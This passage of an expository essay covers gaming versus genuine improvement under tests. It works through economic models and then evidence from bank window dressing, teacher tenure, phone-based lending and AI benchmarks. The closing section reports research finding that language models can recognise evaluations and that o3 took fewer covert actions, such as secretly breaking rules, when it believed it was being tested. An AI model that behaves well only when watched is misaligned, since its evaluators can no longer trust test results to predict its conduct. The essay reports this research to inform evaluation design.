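The principal can do the same with far fewer checks by concentrating them on scores near the mark. It could check 60% of those who score 50 and reduce the share steadily to zero at 53. An unqualified agent could avoid the check by faking a higher score, but the extra points would cost him as much as the lower risk is worth. Only about two applicants in 100 then need a check. This scheme requires the principal to know the cost of gaming fairly well. If faking a point really cost 0.1, an agent at 46 could reach 53 for 0.7 and never face a check.

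Checks are less useful when they wrongly reject honest people. Suppose the principal examines everyone who passes, using a method that rejects one in ten honest people. Improving is then less attractive, so agents will learn at most 1.8 points instead of two, and the method has to catch 64% of gamers to stop gaming completely. The principal also loses a tenth of its qualified applicants, including those who never had any reason to game. At that error rate, a principal with few applicants near the mark may lose more qualified people through monitoring than it gains from improvement.

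## Testing repeatedly over time

When a principal gives two tests of different criteria, an agent may meet one criterion and then give it up to meet the other. A principal can also test the same quality repeatedly, as a teacher does with weekly quizzes or an employer does during probation. Agents then also have to plan for later tests, because one result can affect which test comes next, and what they learn for one test may help them with later ones.

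### Agents who can fail on purpose

Deb and Stewart (2018), in *Optimal adaptive testing*, study agents who can hide their ability but can't fake a success or learn. The principal chooses each task in a series based on earlier results, then passes or fails the agent at the end. An agent who tries succeeds with a probability that depends on his ability at that task. Effort itself doesn't reduce his payoff, and he can also fail on purpose. The principal announces its whole plan in advance. It gains 1 from passing a qualified agent and loses 1 from passing an unqualified one.

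If everyone tries, the principal can choose tasks using a classic result by the statistician David Blackwell. One task is more informative than another if adding random noise to its results would reproduce the other's results. When one task is more informative than all the rest, the principal should use it every time, and repetition makes the test more accurate. Suppose half of all agents are qualified, and that qualified agents succeed at the best task 80% of the time and unqualified ones 40% of the time.

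| Number of tasks | Successes needed | Qualified agents who pass | Unqualified agents who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 2 | 90% | 35% |
| 9 | 6 | 91% | 10% |

Deb and Stewart prove that this advice still holds when agents can fail on purpose, provided that no unqualified agent is better at any task than a qualified one, a condition they call group monotonicity. Then only the number of successes matters, so nobody gains by failing. The principal also doesn't need to commit to its plan, because the verdict it announced is the one it will want to give at the end.

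The condition can fail when agents are specialists, as in one of Deb and Stewart's examples. The version here adds job titles and scales the numbers to 100 applicants for one-task tests.

| Applicants | Chance of success at task 1 | Chance of success at task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 qualified analysts | 50% | 35% |
| 20 qualified negotiators | 20% | 50% |
| 50 unqualified applicants | 40% | 40% |

Task 1 is more informative, because a company could reproduce the results of task 2 by counting 10% of the successes at task 1 and 60% of the failures as successes. But if it passes those who succeed at task 1, it accepts 19 qualified applicants and 20 unqualified ones on average. Failure at task 1 is a slightly better sign. If everyone tried, passing those who failed would let in 31 qualified applicants and 30 unqualified ones. But once the company rewards failure, everyone fails on purpose. Its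 best choice is to use task 2 and reward success, which lets in 20.5 qualified applicants and 20 unqualified ones.

This problem is fairly general. For any task at which some unqualified agent outperforms a qualified one, Deb and Stewart construct a less informative task and a mix of agents for which the principal should not rely on the original task alone.

When a test has several tasks, an agent may also fail one on purpose to influence what follows. In another example, an unqualified agent who succeeds at the first of three tasks must succeed at both of the others to pass, which he does 72% of the time. If he fails the first task, he only has to succeed at the last one, and his chance of passing rises to 84%. He therefore fails the first task on purpose, and the principal does better with a different opening task. This is similar to what economists call the ratchet effect, in which employees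 hold back because a good result would raise their employer's expectations.

The principal can sometimes benefit when agents fail tasks deliberately. One of Deb and Stewart's tests passes agents who succeed at three easy tasks in a row, and also those who fail an easy task and a hard one and then succeed at a second hard one. A few excellent agents never fail an easy task, so they pass the first way. Everyone else has only a one in eight chance of three successes, so they fail the first two tasks deliberately and rely on the last, where their chance of success is 40% or 50%. The principal gains an average of 0.080 per agent, compared with 0.074 from the best test designed for agents who always try.

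A test like this works only if the principal can commit to its rules. Suppose an excellent agent fails an easy task once in a thousand attempts. If he succeeds at the first task and fails the second, the principal will still want to pass him, because it can tell he is excellent from the fact that nobody else would have taken that route. But if other agents expected such leniency, they would also try at the first task, and the two routes would no longer separate excellent agents from the rest.

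### Probation when unqualified workers can imitate qualified ones

A principal can still use a very informative task when agents can only hide their ability, but gaming limits how informative a test can be, even if the principal has plenty of time. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) shows this limit for an employer with a new worker on probation. The worker is either qualified or unqualified, and this never changes. At each moment, the employer can hire him, dismiss him or pay to continue testing him.

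While testing a worker, the employer chooses how quickly passes and failures can arrive. A pass, which leads to hiring, can arrive only while the worker performs to a high standard, and a failure, which leads to dismissal, only while he doesn't. Passes can arrive faster if the employer looks mostly for excellent work, and failures can if it looks mostly for misconduct. Qualified workers always perform to a high standard. Unqualified workers can imitate them, but doing so lowers their payoff by c per unit of time.

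An unqualified worker has no reason to imitate as long as

pass rate × (H − V) + failure rate × (V − F) ≤ c,

where H is his payoff if the employer hires him, F is his payoff if it dismisses him, and V is what he expects from staying on probation without imitating. The left side is what he would gain from imitation per unit of time, since it gives him a chance of a pass and removes the risk of a failure. If this gain exceeds c, he imitates, both kinds of worker produce the same results, and the employer learns nothing. Cetemen and Dilmé therefore describe the inequality as an information budget. More intensive testing can yield less information if it breaks the budget.

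In a numerical example from the paper, the worker's payoff is 1 if hired and −1 if dismissed. The employer gains 1 from hiring a qualified worker and loses 1 from hiring an unqualified one. Imitation costs 1.6 per unit of time, testing costs 0.25, and both sides discount the future at a rate of 1. Suppose V is −0.44, so a pass is worth 1.44 to the unqualified worker and avoiding failure is worth 0.56. Without making imitation worthwhile, the employer can set a pass rate of up to 1.11 with no failures, a failure rate of up to 2.88 with no passes, or both rates at 0.8. At a pass rate of 1.5, imitation would be worth about 2.2 per unit of time, which exceeds its cost of 1.6, so every unqualified worker would imitate.

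### Looking only for passes or only for failures

The employer's gain from testing and the budget are both linear in the two rates, so the employer spends the whole budget on whichever kind of evidence is worth more per unit of budget. When the employer thinks the worker is probably unqualified, the worker is close to dismissal and has little to lose from a failure, so searching for failures uses little of the budget. As the employer's opinion of the worker improves, the worker expects more from staying and has less to gain from a pass, which makes searching for passes more attractive.

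The employer looks for both at once only at a stationary belief, an estimate of the worker that stays the same while no news arrives. Solving the model with the numbers above gives this policy.

| Estimated chance that the worker is qualified | What the employer does | What happens to the estimate without news |
|---|---|---|
| Below 31% | Dismisses him | – |
| 31% to 34% | Looks only for failures | Rises to 34% |
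| 34% | Looks for both at equal rates | Stays the same |
| 34% to 58% | Looks only for passes | Falls to 34% |
| Above 58% | Hires him | – |

The kind of evidence the employer looks for determines who waits longer. If the initial estimate is 50%, the employer looks for passes. A qualified worker has a 48% chance of passing before the estimate falls to 34%, and he waits 1.05 units of time on average for a decision. An unqualified worker can't pass, so he waits for the estimate to fall and then for a failure, which takes 1.80 units on average. If the initial estimate is 32%, the employer looks for failures, and the qualified worker waits longer, 1.28 units compared with 1.16 for the unqualified worker.

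Testing also slows down while no news arrives. When the estimate starts at 50%, the pass rate falls from 1.27 to 1.11. As the estimate drops, an unqualified worker's prospects get worse, so a pass is worth more to him. The employer lowers the rate to stay within its budget, not because it has lost interest in the worker.

The employer eventually makes the right decision about everyone it tests, so its errors are all about people it never tests. For example, an employer that hires at once when its estimate is 60% will be wrong about two in five of those workers. If imitation cost 1.0 or less per unit of time, the employer in this example would never test anyone for long. If imitation cost between 1.0 and 1.5, the employer would look only for passes until it reached the stationary belief. If testing cost the employer at least twice as much, any probation would begin with the employer looking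 only for failures.

Without the threat of imitation, the employer would also test at more extreme estimates, but it would sometimes dismiss a qualified worker because no pass had arrived. The threat prevents such dismissals because an unqualified worker close to dismissal has so little left to lose that the employer can search for failures very intensively. The employer learns more this way than by waiting for a pass.

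### What commitment changes

In the policy above, the employer always does what seems best at the time. Cetemen and Dilmé prove that an employer that could commit in advance would either decide immediately or keep its testing rates constant. In the example, with an initial estimate of 50%, the best committed policy is to look for passes at a rate of 1.6 and never dismiss anyone. An unqualified worker then stays on probation forever with a payoff of 0, so a pass is worth only 1 to him, and the employer can look for passes faster without provoking imitation. Its expected gain rises from 0.10 to 0.13.

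This policy is hard to keep to. After three units of time without a pass, the employer would be more than 99% sure that the worker was unqualified, but would have to keep paying for probation. If the worker expected the employer to give up and dismiss him, a pass would be worth more to him and he would start imitating. In other cases, the best policy the employer can commit to is to search for failures as fast as possible, allow occasional passes, and refuse to hire without a pass even when almost certain that the worker is qualified.

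Even the policy without commitment assumes that the employer must hire after a pass and dismiss after a failure. Cetemen and Dilmé report that when the employer can ignore results, both sides randomise in some cases, which makes their behaviour less predictable.

### When effort accumulates

Agents in both models have fixed abilities. If agents can improve, repeated testing also gives them a reason to learn, because they can reuse what they learn in later tests.

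Harris and colleagues show this with a harder version of Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom. An hour of cheating adds three marks to either the test or the homework, while an hour of studying adds one mark to each. In a single round, no weighting of the test and homework makes studying worthwhile. But suppose there are several rounds, the two count equally, and whatever a student learns helps just as much in every later round.

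| Rounds still to come | Total gain from an hour of studying now | Total gain from an hour of cheating now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

The student in this example studies in every round except the last, so the teacher needs to prevent cheating only in the final round. Before then, the student has to believe that later rounds will take place. Harris and colleagues prove that weighted sums are still enough with many rounds, though the weights may have to change from round to round.

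They also find that if students retain anything, enough rounds will get them to study. If a tenth of each hour's learning carries over, five further rounds are enough to make studying as good as cheating. This assumes that the retained tenth never fades. If students instead kept 30% of their knowledge from each round to the next, an hour of studying would add 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 and so on, which never exceeds 1.43, so cheating would remain better however many rounds there were.

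### How patience and memory lower the cost of improving

Huang and colleagues include this fading in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, where agents move between levels. An agent moves up after reaching the next level's pass mark and down after falling below the current level's mark. Higher levels bring larger rewards in each period. The discount factor β is the value of a reward in the next period relative to the same reward now. The retention factor γ is again the share of an attribute that survives each period. Each point of improvement reduces the agent's payoff by c+, and each point of gaming reduces it by c−.

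A point learned today leaves γ points tomorrow, which the agent would otherwise have to learn again. This saves γc+ tomorrow, worth βγc+ today, so the effective cost of improving is

(1 − βγ)c+.

Huang and colleagues prove that if the effective cost of improving is greater than c−, the cost of gaming, agents never improve, wherever the principal sets its marks. With β = 0.9 and γ = 0.8, the effective cost is 0.28 times c+. If improving costs three times as much as gaming, its effective cost is 0.84 times c−, so improvement is possible. If it costs four times as much, its effective cost is 1.12 times c−, and agents only game. Improving can therefore cost up to about 3.6 times as much as gaming, whereas in a single test with one score it can cost no more than gaming.

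The total cost of keeping a score of 1 forever, starting from 0, gives the same answer. Gaming costs 1 per point here.

| Method | Cost in the first period | Cost in each later period | Total, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Improving at three times the cost | 3 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| Improving at four times the cost | 4 | 0.8 | 11.2 |

Even when the effective cost is below c−, the pass mark must be within a suitable range for agents to improve. Suppose there is one mark, improving costs three times as much as gaming, and being above the mark is worth 1 in each period. The paper's formulas then imply that any mark up to about 1.19 gets every agent to improve, even one who starts at 0. Between 1.19 and about 1.49, only agents who start close enough to the mark improve, and above 1.49 none do.

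A high pass mark encourages gaming when tests are repeated, although raising it is the standard defence against gaming in a single test. An agent who fakes the points he has forgotten has to fake more of them each period, and eventually he gives up. A higher pass mark makes him give up sooner, which leaves fewer tests in which having learned a point would save him from faking one.

### Climbing a ladder of tests

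Forgetting also limits how far agents can climb, because those with more skill lose more of it each period. Huang and colleagues show that the principal can remove this limit if reaching a higher level gives agents a "leg-up" in learning, for example because a higher class has better teaching. Suppose each level above the lowest adds 0.1 to an agent's attribute every period, and the retention factor is again 0.8. An agent on the second level with an attribute of 0.5 forgets 0.1 and gains 0.1 from the level, so he stays at 0.5 without effort.

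The principal can therefore set the marks at 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and so on, where the leg-up exactly replaces what agents forget. Lower marks would let agents game their way up and learn the rest from the next level's leg-up, while higher marks would require constant effort to stay at the same level. With marks at 0.5 intervals, honest agents can reach any level if the rewards are large enough and improving costs at most about 2.6 times as much as gaming. This limit is stricter than the earlier one of 3.6 because the leg-up also helps agents who game their way to a promotion.

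Huang and colleagues simulated such a ladder, using American credit scores as starting points and assumed values for everything else. The results suggest that a principal should use cautious estimates of how patient its agents are and how much they retain. When the principal overestimated retention by 10%, it lost 82% of the value it could have achieved, and eventually every agent gamed. When it underestimated retention by 10%, it lost only 0.4%. When it overestimated patience by 10%, it lost 33%. Both overestimates led the principal to set a ladder too demanding for honest agents.

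In *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, Huang and colleagues compare an agent that never games with one that never improves. Both climb a ladder where results are partly random and the principal can leave an agent at the same level when it is unsure. Each agent responds only to the immediate reward, and there is no leg-up.

If the marks rise in small enough steps, an agent who never games spends most of his time at or near the top level. An agent who never improves forgets what he knew at the start, so his true attribute falls to zero. He then stays around the highest level still worth faking from zero, which can be the top level if its mark is too low. With small steps, never gaming can also bring a higher average payoff over time, even though improving by a point takes more effort than faking one. This advantage disappears if gaming takes far less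 effort than improving or if the rewards are very large.

The simulations used similar costs, 0.80 for improving and 0.75 for gaming. Dividing the same range into more levels increased the honest agent's advantage. Other simulations had agents choose at random between improving and gaming. When these agents improved less than about a tenth of the time, the principal's decisions were less accurate than if they had never improved, because a little improvement took them up to levels where they could then game the test.

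These comparisons show that an agent can end up better off by sticking to honesty, but not that he would choose to. Someone who thinks only about the next test will game whenever that takes less effort, because he ignores the effort that learning would save him later. The researchers also trained a simulated agent to maximise its rewards over 2,500 periods, and found that it could end up improving more than it gamed, especially when the steps between levels were small. Repetition therefore helps most with agents who expect to take many more tests and give weight to those later results when preparing for the next one.

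## Evidence from banks, teachers, loan applicants and AI benchmarks

The theory predicts that agents will respond to a test in whatever way takes the least effort, and that those closest to the pass mark will respond most. Banks are a good place to check this because they report to regulators on known dates, and transaction records show what they do on other days.

### What banks do before a reporting date

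Banks must maintain a leverage ratio (core capital divided by total exposures) of at least 3% and a liquidity ratio of at least 1. A bank can raise its leverage ratio by adding capital or shrinking its exposures. If the regulator looks only at the last day of the quarter, the bank needs to shrink them only for that day.

Banks can easily shrink their repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a bank borrows cash for a short time, often overnight, and pledges a security as collateral. The security stays on the bank's balance sheet and the cash is added, so total exposures grow. A bank with €30 billion of capital and €1,050 billion of exposures has a leverage ratio of 2.86%. It can let €50 billion of repos run out just before the quarter ends, report exactly 3%, and borrow the money again afterwards, a practice regulators call window dressing.

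In *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, Bassi, Behn and colleagues used confidential data on individual transactions to reconstruct the daily repo books of 36 large euro area banks from September 2016 to June 2021. The banks cut their repos by about 12.5% (€66 billion in total) before the end of a quarter and by up to 25% (€132 billion) before the end of a year. The same pattern appeared at the end of every quarter in the data.

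A fall at the end of a quarter could have an innocent cause, such as clients needing less funding. Bassi and colleagues therefore looked at when banks cut repos of different lengths. A one-week repo that begins six trading days before the reporting date will have ended by then, so it doesn't affect the reported ratio, but one that begins slightly later will still be on the balance sheet. Banks started to cut two-week repos ten or eleven trading days ahead and one-week repos five or six days ahead, but they cut overnight repos only in the last two days. A general fall in business would not follow the reporting calendar so closely. Interest rates on repos also fell, which suggests that the banks wanted to borrow less. If lenders had been holding back their cash, banks would have had to pay more for it.

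Some banks had more to gain than others. Those with low leverage ratios are closer to the legal minimum. The largest banks also face a separate test, which scores each one on how much its failure would damage the world's financial system. A bank with a high score is classed as a global systemically important bank (G-SIB) and has a higher capital requirement. The score is based mostly on year-end figures.

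| | Cut in repos at the end of a quarter | Further cut at the end of a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average bank | €1.8 billion | €2.5 billion |
| Extra cut by banks in the lower half of leverage ratios | €1.7 billion | €2.3 billion |
| Extra cut by G-SIBs | €2.7 billion | €4.9 billion |

If the two halves contain equal numbers of banks, these figures imply quarter-end cuts of roughly €2.7 billion for a bank in the lower half and €1 billion for one in the upper half. A pass mark should produce this difference, but an agent comfortably above it should do nothing, so the banks in the upper half must have had other reasons to cut. Investors may reward a higher ratio even when the regulator does not, and the G-SIB score gives large banks a reason to shrink whatever their leverage ratio.

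Gaming the G-SIB score can also hurt banks that don't do it. In *Closing the blinds on banks' window dressing*, a European Central Bank (ECB) blog post, Bassi, Behn and colleagues (2024) explain that the score measures each bank relative to the others. When some banks shrink for the reporting date, the rest look more important and may face a requirement that is too high. They report that scores based on year-end data are up to 15% lower than scores calculated at other times of the year. They also cite estimates that window dressing let up to 13 banks lower their capital requirements between 2014 and 2020, and that three of them avoided the G-SIB label entirely.

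Some year-end falls have other causes, though. Naylor, Corrias and Welz studied derivatives traded directly between institutions and attributed about half of the year-end contraction to the G-SIB rules. That half still came to €30 trillion in notional value, the face value used to calculate payments, or about 5% of global activity.

### Whether Europe raised its pass mark

The standard defence against gaming is to raise the requirement by as much as agents can fake. Qiu and Shan see an example in the ECB's decision to raise the required leverage ratio for some banks. The ECB first did this in its 2023 review, adding an average of 0.1 percentage points to the 3% minimum for six banks (ECB, 2023).

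That is small compared with the gaming. According to the ECB blog post, banks' reported quarter-end leverage ratios differed from their quarterly averages by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points in several cases, and by 0.9 in one. To ensure that a bank with a 0.4-point gap averaged 3%, the regulator would have to require 3.4% on the reporting date. A requirement of 3.1% would cover only a quarter of that gap. The comparison is rough, because the six banks with the add-on may not be the ones with the widest gaps.

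The add-on also had other purposes. Andrea Enria, then chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, discussed it in answers to journalists published with the *Introductory statement* (2023). Enria mentioned large positions in derivatives and in securities financing, which includes repos, and called unusual movements around reporting dates "an additional element". A bank with risky derivative positions may need more capital. For such a bank, a higher requirement corrects the regulator's real criterion and does not make the test stricter than that criterion.

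The ECB's choice of banks also differs from the theory. In the models, the principal raises the mark for everyone because it can't see who is gaming. The ECB could see which banks' ratios jumped around the reporting date, so its policy is closer to detecting gaming and penalising it. The ECB has since extended the measure to more banks, applying an add-on averaging 16 basis points to 14 banks, up from 13 banks in the previous review (ECB 2025).

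### Whether Europe tests in sequence and America tests at once

Qiu and Shan also compare how European and American banks report. European banks report their leverage ratio at the end of each quarter and their liquidity ratio at the end of each month, which Qiu and Shan consider a sequence of tests with raised standards. Large American banks report both ratios daily, which they consider a simultaneous test. They argue that both systems could be right if European regulators mainly want to prevent gaming and American regulators mainly want banks to improve. They also suggest that the regulators may have different beliefs about what their banks are doing. In support, they cite reports of window dressing by European banks, and say that American banks have not been caught doing the same and tend to maintain the changes they make.

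This would fit their theorems, in which a fixed order works better against gaming and joint tests work better for improvement. But the European tests are less sequential than they look, because the last day of a quarter is also the last day of a month. Four times a year, both ratios describe the same balance sheet on the same day. Even if the bank reports them on separate forms, it can't use one set of assets to satisfy the liquidity test on 31 March and another to satisfy the leverage test that day. It can only look different on 31 March from how it looks mid-month, which is what Bassi and colleagues found.

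It is also doubtful that repos let a bank trade one ratio against the other. Qiu and Shan suggest that a bank can expand its repos to improve its liquidity ratio, then contract them to improve its leverage ratio. The contraction does help the leverage ratio, but a repo of two weeks or less falls due within the thirty days the liquidity ratio covers, so the repayment counts as an outflow. Suppose a bank has liquid assets of 90 and expected outflows of 100, a ratio of 0.9. If it borrows 20 for a week against an illiquid security, it has 110 against 120, a ratio of 0.92. The ratio never reaches 1, however much the bank borrows this way. If the bank pledges a government bond instead, it mostly swaps one liquid asset for another.

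The data show no sign of a trade-off either. Bassi and colleagues found that banks with different liquidity ratios did not differ in how much they cut their repos. If banks were switching between two conflicting tests, those with little spare liquidity should have behaved differently. The two ratios may still conflict in other transactions, such as buying liquid assets with long-term borrowing.

The larger problem is that the two reporting systems measure different things. According to *Regulatory Incentives and Quarter-End Dynamics in the Repo Market* (Egelhof, Martin and Zinsmeister, 2017), banks from the euro area, Switzerland and Japan reported their leverage ratio as of the last day of the quarter, while American and British banks reported most of its components as averages of daily values. Averages are much harder to game. If a bank with a true ratio of 3% cuts its exposures by a tenth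 for only the last day of the quarter, it reports about 3.3% under the first system, but a ratio based on daily averages stays close to 3%.

| How long the cut lasts | Ratio on the last day | Average over a quarter of 60 trading days |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 days | 3.33% | 3.01% |
| Last 20 days | 3.33% | 3.10% |
| Whole quarter | 3.33% | 3.33% |

The last column divides the bank's capital by its average exposures. Under the average, a two-day cut has about a thirtieth of the effect it has under the snapshot. To get the full benefit, the bank has to keep its exposures down for the whole quarter, which is what Qiu and Shan call an investment. They acknowledge that daily and average reporting stops American banks from improving their ratios temporarily. This weakens their comparison, because the reporting would have that effect even if there were only one ratio and so no order to choose.

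It also suggests that the way regulators measure the ratio may determine whether banks game or improve, which would explain why American banks maintain their changes. If gaming a daily average takes as long as improving it, a bank has little reason to game. Qiu and Shan instead read regulators as choosing a procedure to suit their aims or their beliefs about banks. But if the American rules cause the difference in behaviour, that difference can't also justify the rules.

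The contrast between the regions is also only partial. In March 2026, the Federal Reserve proposed using averages for some parts of the American G-SIB calculation that it still measured on a single date each year, to reduce the effects of temporary changes. The European Union now requires large banks to report quarterly averages and daily amounts for securities financing. In March 2024, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, consulted on using daily averages for the most important G-SIB indicators. All of these responses to window dressing change, or would change, what regulators measure rather than the order in which they measure it.

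To isolate the effect of procedure, a regulator would have to keep the measurement the same and change only the dates. For example, it could take snapshots of both ratios on 31 March for some banks, and for others take a snapshot of the liquidity ratio on 15 March and of the leverage ratio on 31 March. If the criteria conflict and banks game them, more banks should pass when the dates differ. Neither the bank studies nor the studies of teachers, borrowers and AI models below make this comparison, so none of them directly tests the ordering theorems.

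### Teachers who are up for tenure

Letting its repos run out for two days does not make a bank safer, but teachers' responses to a test are harder to classify as gaming or improvement. *Screening with Multitasking* (Dinerstein and Opper, 2022) studies a New York City reform that gave more weight in tenure decisions to value-added, a measure of how much a teacher raises pupils' test scores. Because tenure makes a teacher's job much more secure, the reform gave untenured teachers a strong reason to raise their value-added.

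The teachers did raise pupils' scores, but they also did less for pupils in ways that the tenure decision did not take into account. Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom model would predict this shift of effort. It is partly improvement and partly gaming, since the scores really rose but other outcomes got worse.

Dinerstein and Opper found that the measure became a better guide to who is a good teacher when teachers responded to it. The teachers who raised their value-added most were also better at improving the outcomes that the tenure decision ignored, so their response made them more likely to get tenure. The city sees only part of what teachers do, so it chooses whom to keep less well than it would with full information. Dinerstein and Opper estimate that the teachers' response closed 28% of that gap.

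This fits Frankel and Kartik's finding that gaming does less harm when better agents are also better at raising their scores. Dinerstein and Opper give three conditions that together guarantee better selection: teachers value keeping their jobs about equally, those who are better overall find it easier to raise the measured output, and teachers and the employer want similar things for pupils. The first condition could easily fail elsewhere. If some mediocre teachers were desperate to stay and some excellent ones had other offers, the mediocre ones might do the most to raise their measured output.

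Better selection also has a drawback for pupils taught before a teacher's tenure decision, who lose some of the teaching that the measure ignores. Later pupils benefit from the better choice of teachers, so a school system has more to gain if tenured teachers stay for decades than if they soon leave.

### Phone users who want a good rating

Some lenders in Kenya use data from an applicant's phone to decide whether to offer a small loan. People who make many calls may be better credit risks, but making more calls doesn't make someone a better risk. Almost any change applicants make to their phone use to get a loan is therefore gaming rather than improvement. Under the theory, these lenders should give less weight to features that people can easily change.

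Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested this advice in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. They built a phone app that worked like a digital lender's and recruited people in Kenya to use it. They first paid participants to change particular habits, such as how many calls they made. They measured how hard each habit was to fake by how much people changed it for a given payment. Outgoing calls and messages, for example, were easier to change than incoming ones, which depend on other people.

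The researchers then used these estimates to build decision rules that accounted for gaming, and compared them with standard machine learning rules, which are based only on what best predicted outcomes in past data. Participants earned money if a rule put them in the favoured category, such as people with high incomes. When participants knew how the rules worked, the rules that accounted for gaming classified them more accurately than the standard ones.

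This experiment is unusual because it measured the cost of gaming, which most of the theory assumes the principal already knows. A lender could copy the method by paying a sample of customers to change their behaviour before it chooses its weights. But the participants competed for small payments, not loans, and the researchers did not observe whether anyone repaid a debt. People who need a loan might try harder to game the test, and they would have more time to learn how from one another.

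### Higher scores and better AI models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. The agent is the company that develops a model, since it decides what to train the model on and which version to submit. It wants a high score because customers and investors pay attention to the rankings. Its model can score higher by becoming more capable in general or by becoming better at that kind of test.

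Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) separate these two causes in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They distinguish training on the test's own questions, which is plainly cheating, from training on the test task. A developer that trains a model on many multiple-choice questions has not leaked any answers, but the model will do better on a multiple-choice benchmark than an equally capable model that has seen few of them. Its advantage resembles that of a student who has learned exam technique.

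"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared more than fifty language models on two benchmarks, one of multiple-choice questions from many subjects and one of school mathematics problems. Models from after November 2023 scored higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power, so developers seemed to have found better methods. The researchers then trained every model, old and new, on the same practice tasks and tested it again, and the newer models' advantage disappeared. These models are now long out of date, and the result does not mean that later progress was only test preparation, but the method of giving every model the same practice before comparing them still applies.

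The remedy works for the same reason as giving every college applicant a tutor. It is less wasteful for models than for students, because a model that has already had plenty of practice gains little from more, and the extra practice takes up no student's time. However, the evaluator has to be able to train the models it tests, and a company that keeps its model private may not allow this. The practice tasks also have to be similar enough to the benchmark for the unprepared models to catch up.

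Developers can also raise a score by choosing what to submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, producing a public ranking. It found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

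Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions, and chance typically moves each version's rating up or down by 10 points. The highest rating will then be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions really differ, part of the top version's lead is real, because the company has found the version that voters like best. Collecting new votes on that version would show how much of its lead was luck.

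Some companies could also learn more about the test than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's voting data, while 83 models with publicly available weights received less than 30% combined. In an experiment, training on more of this data improved a model's results on questions like the Arena's by up to 112% in relative terms. Like unequal access to tutors, unequal access to this data makes the ranking less accurate.

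Selective submission also lets developers use a version of the two-step strategy. In April 2025, the Llama 4 model that ranked near the top of the Arena was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one the public could download. A company that can submit a different version to each benchmark can do well on every benchmark without having a single model that does well on all of them. Evaluators can prevent this by running every benchmark on the same frozen version, which makes the test simultaneous in the theory's sense even if the benchmarks run on different days.

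Freezing the model does not help if it behaves differently during tests. The carmakers' defeat devices worked this way. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test material from ordinary use in 1,000 samples drawn from 61 data sets. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Human judges scored 0.92. A model needs this ability to behave well only during tests, though having it does not mean the model will game them.

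In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from its users. In tests unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Such a drop would usually be read as a large improvement in the model.

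But the model often mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. The researchers varied this awareness and found that the model took fewer covert actions when it believed it was in a test than when it believed it was not. Part of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests, but the researchers could not say how much.
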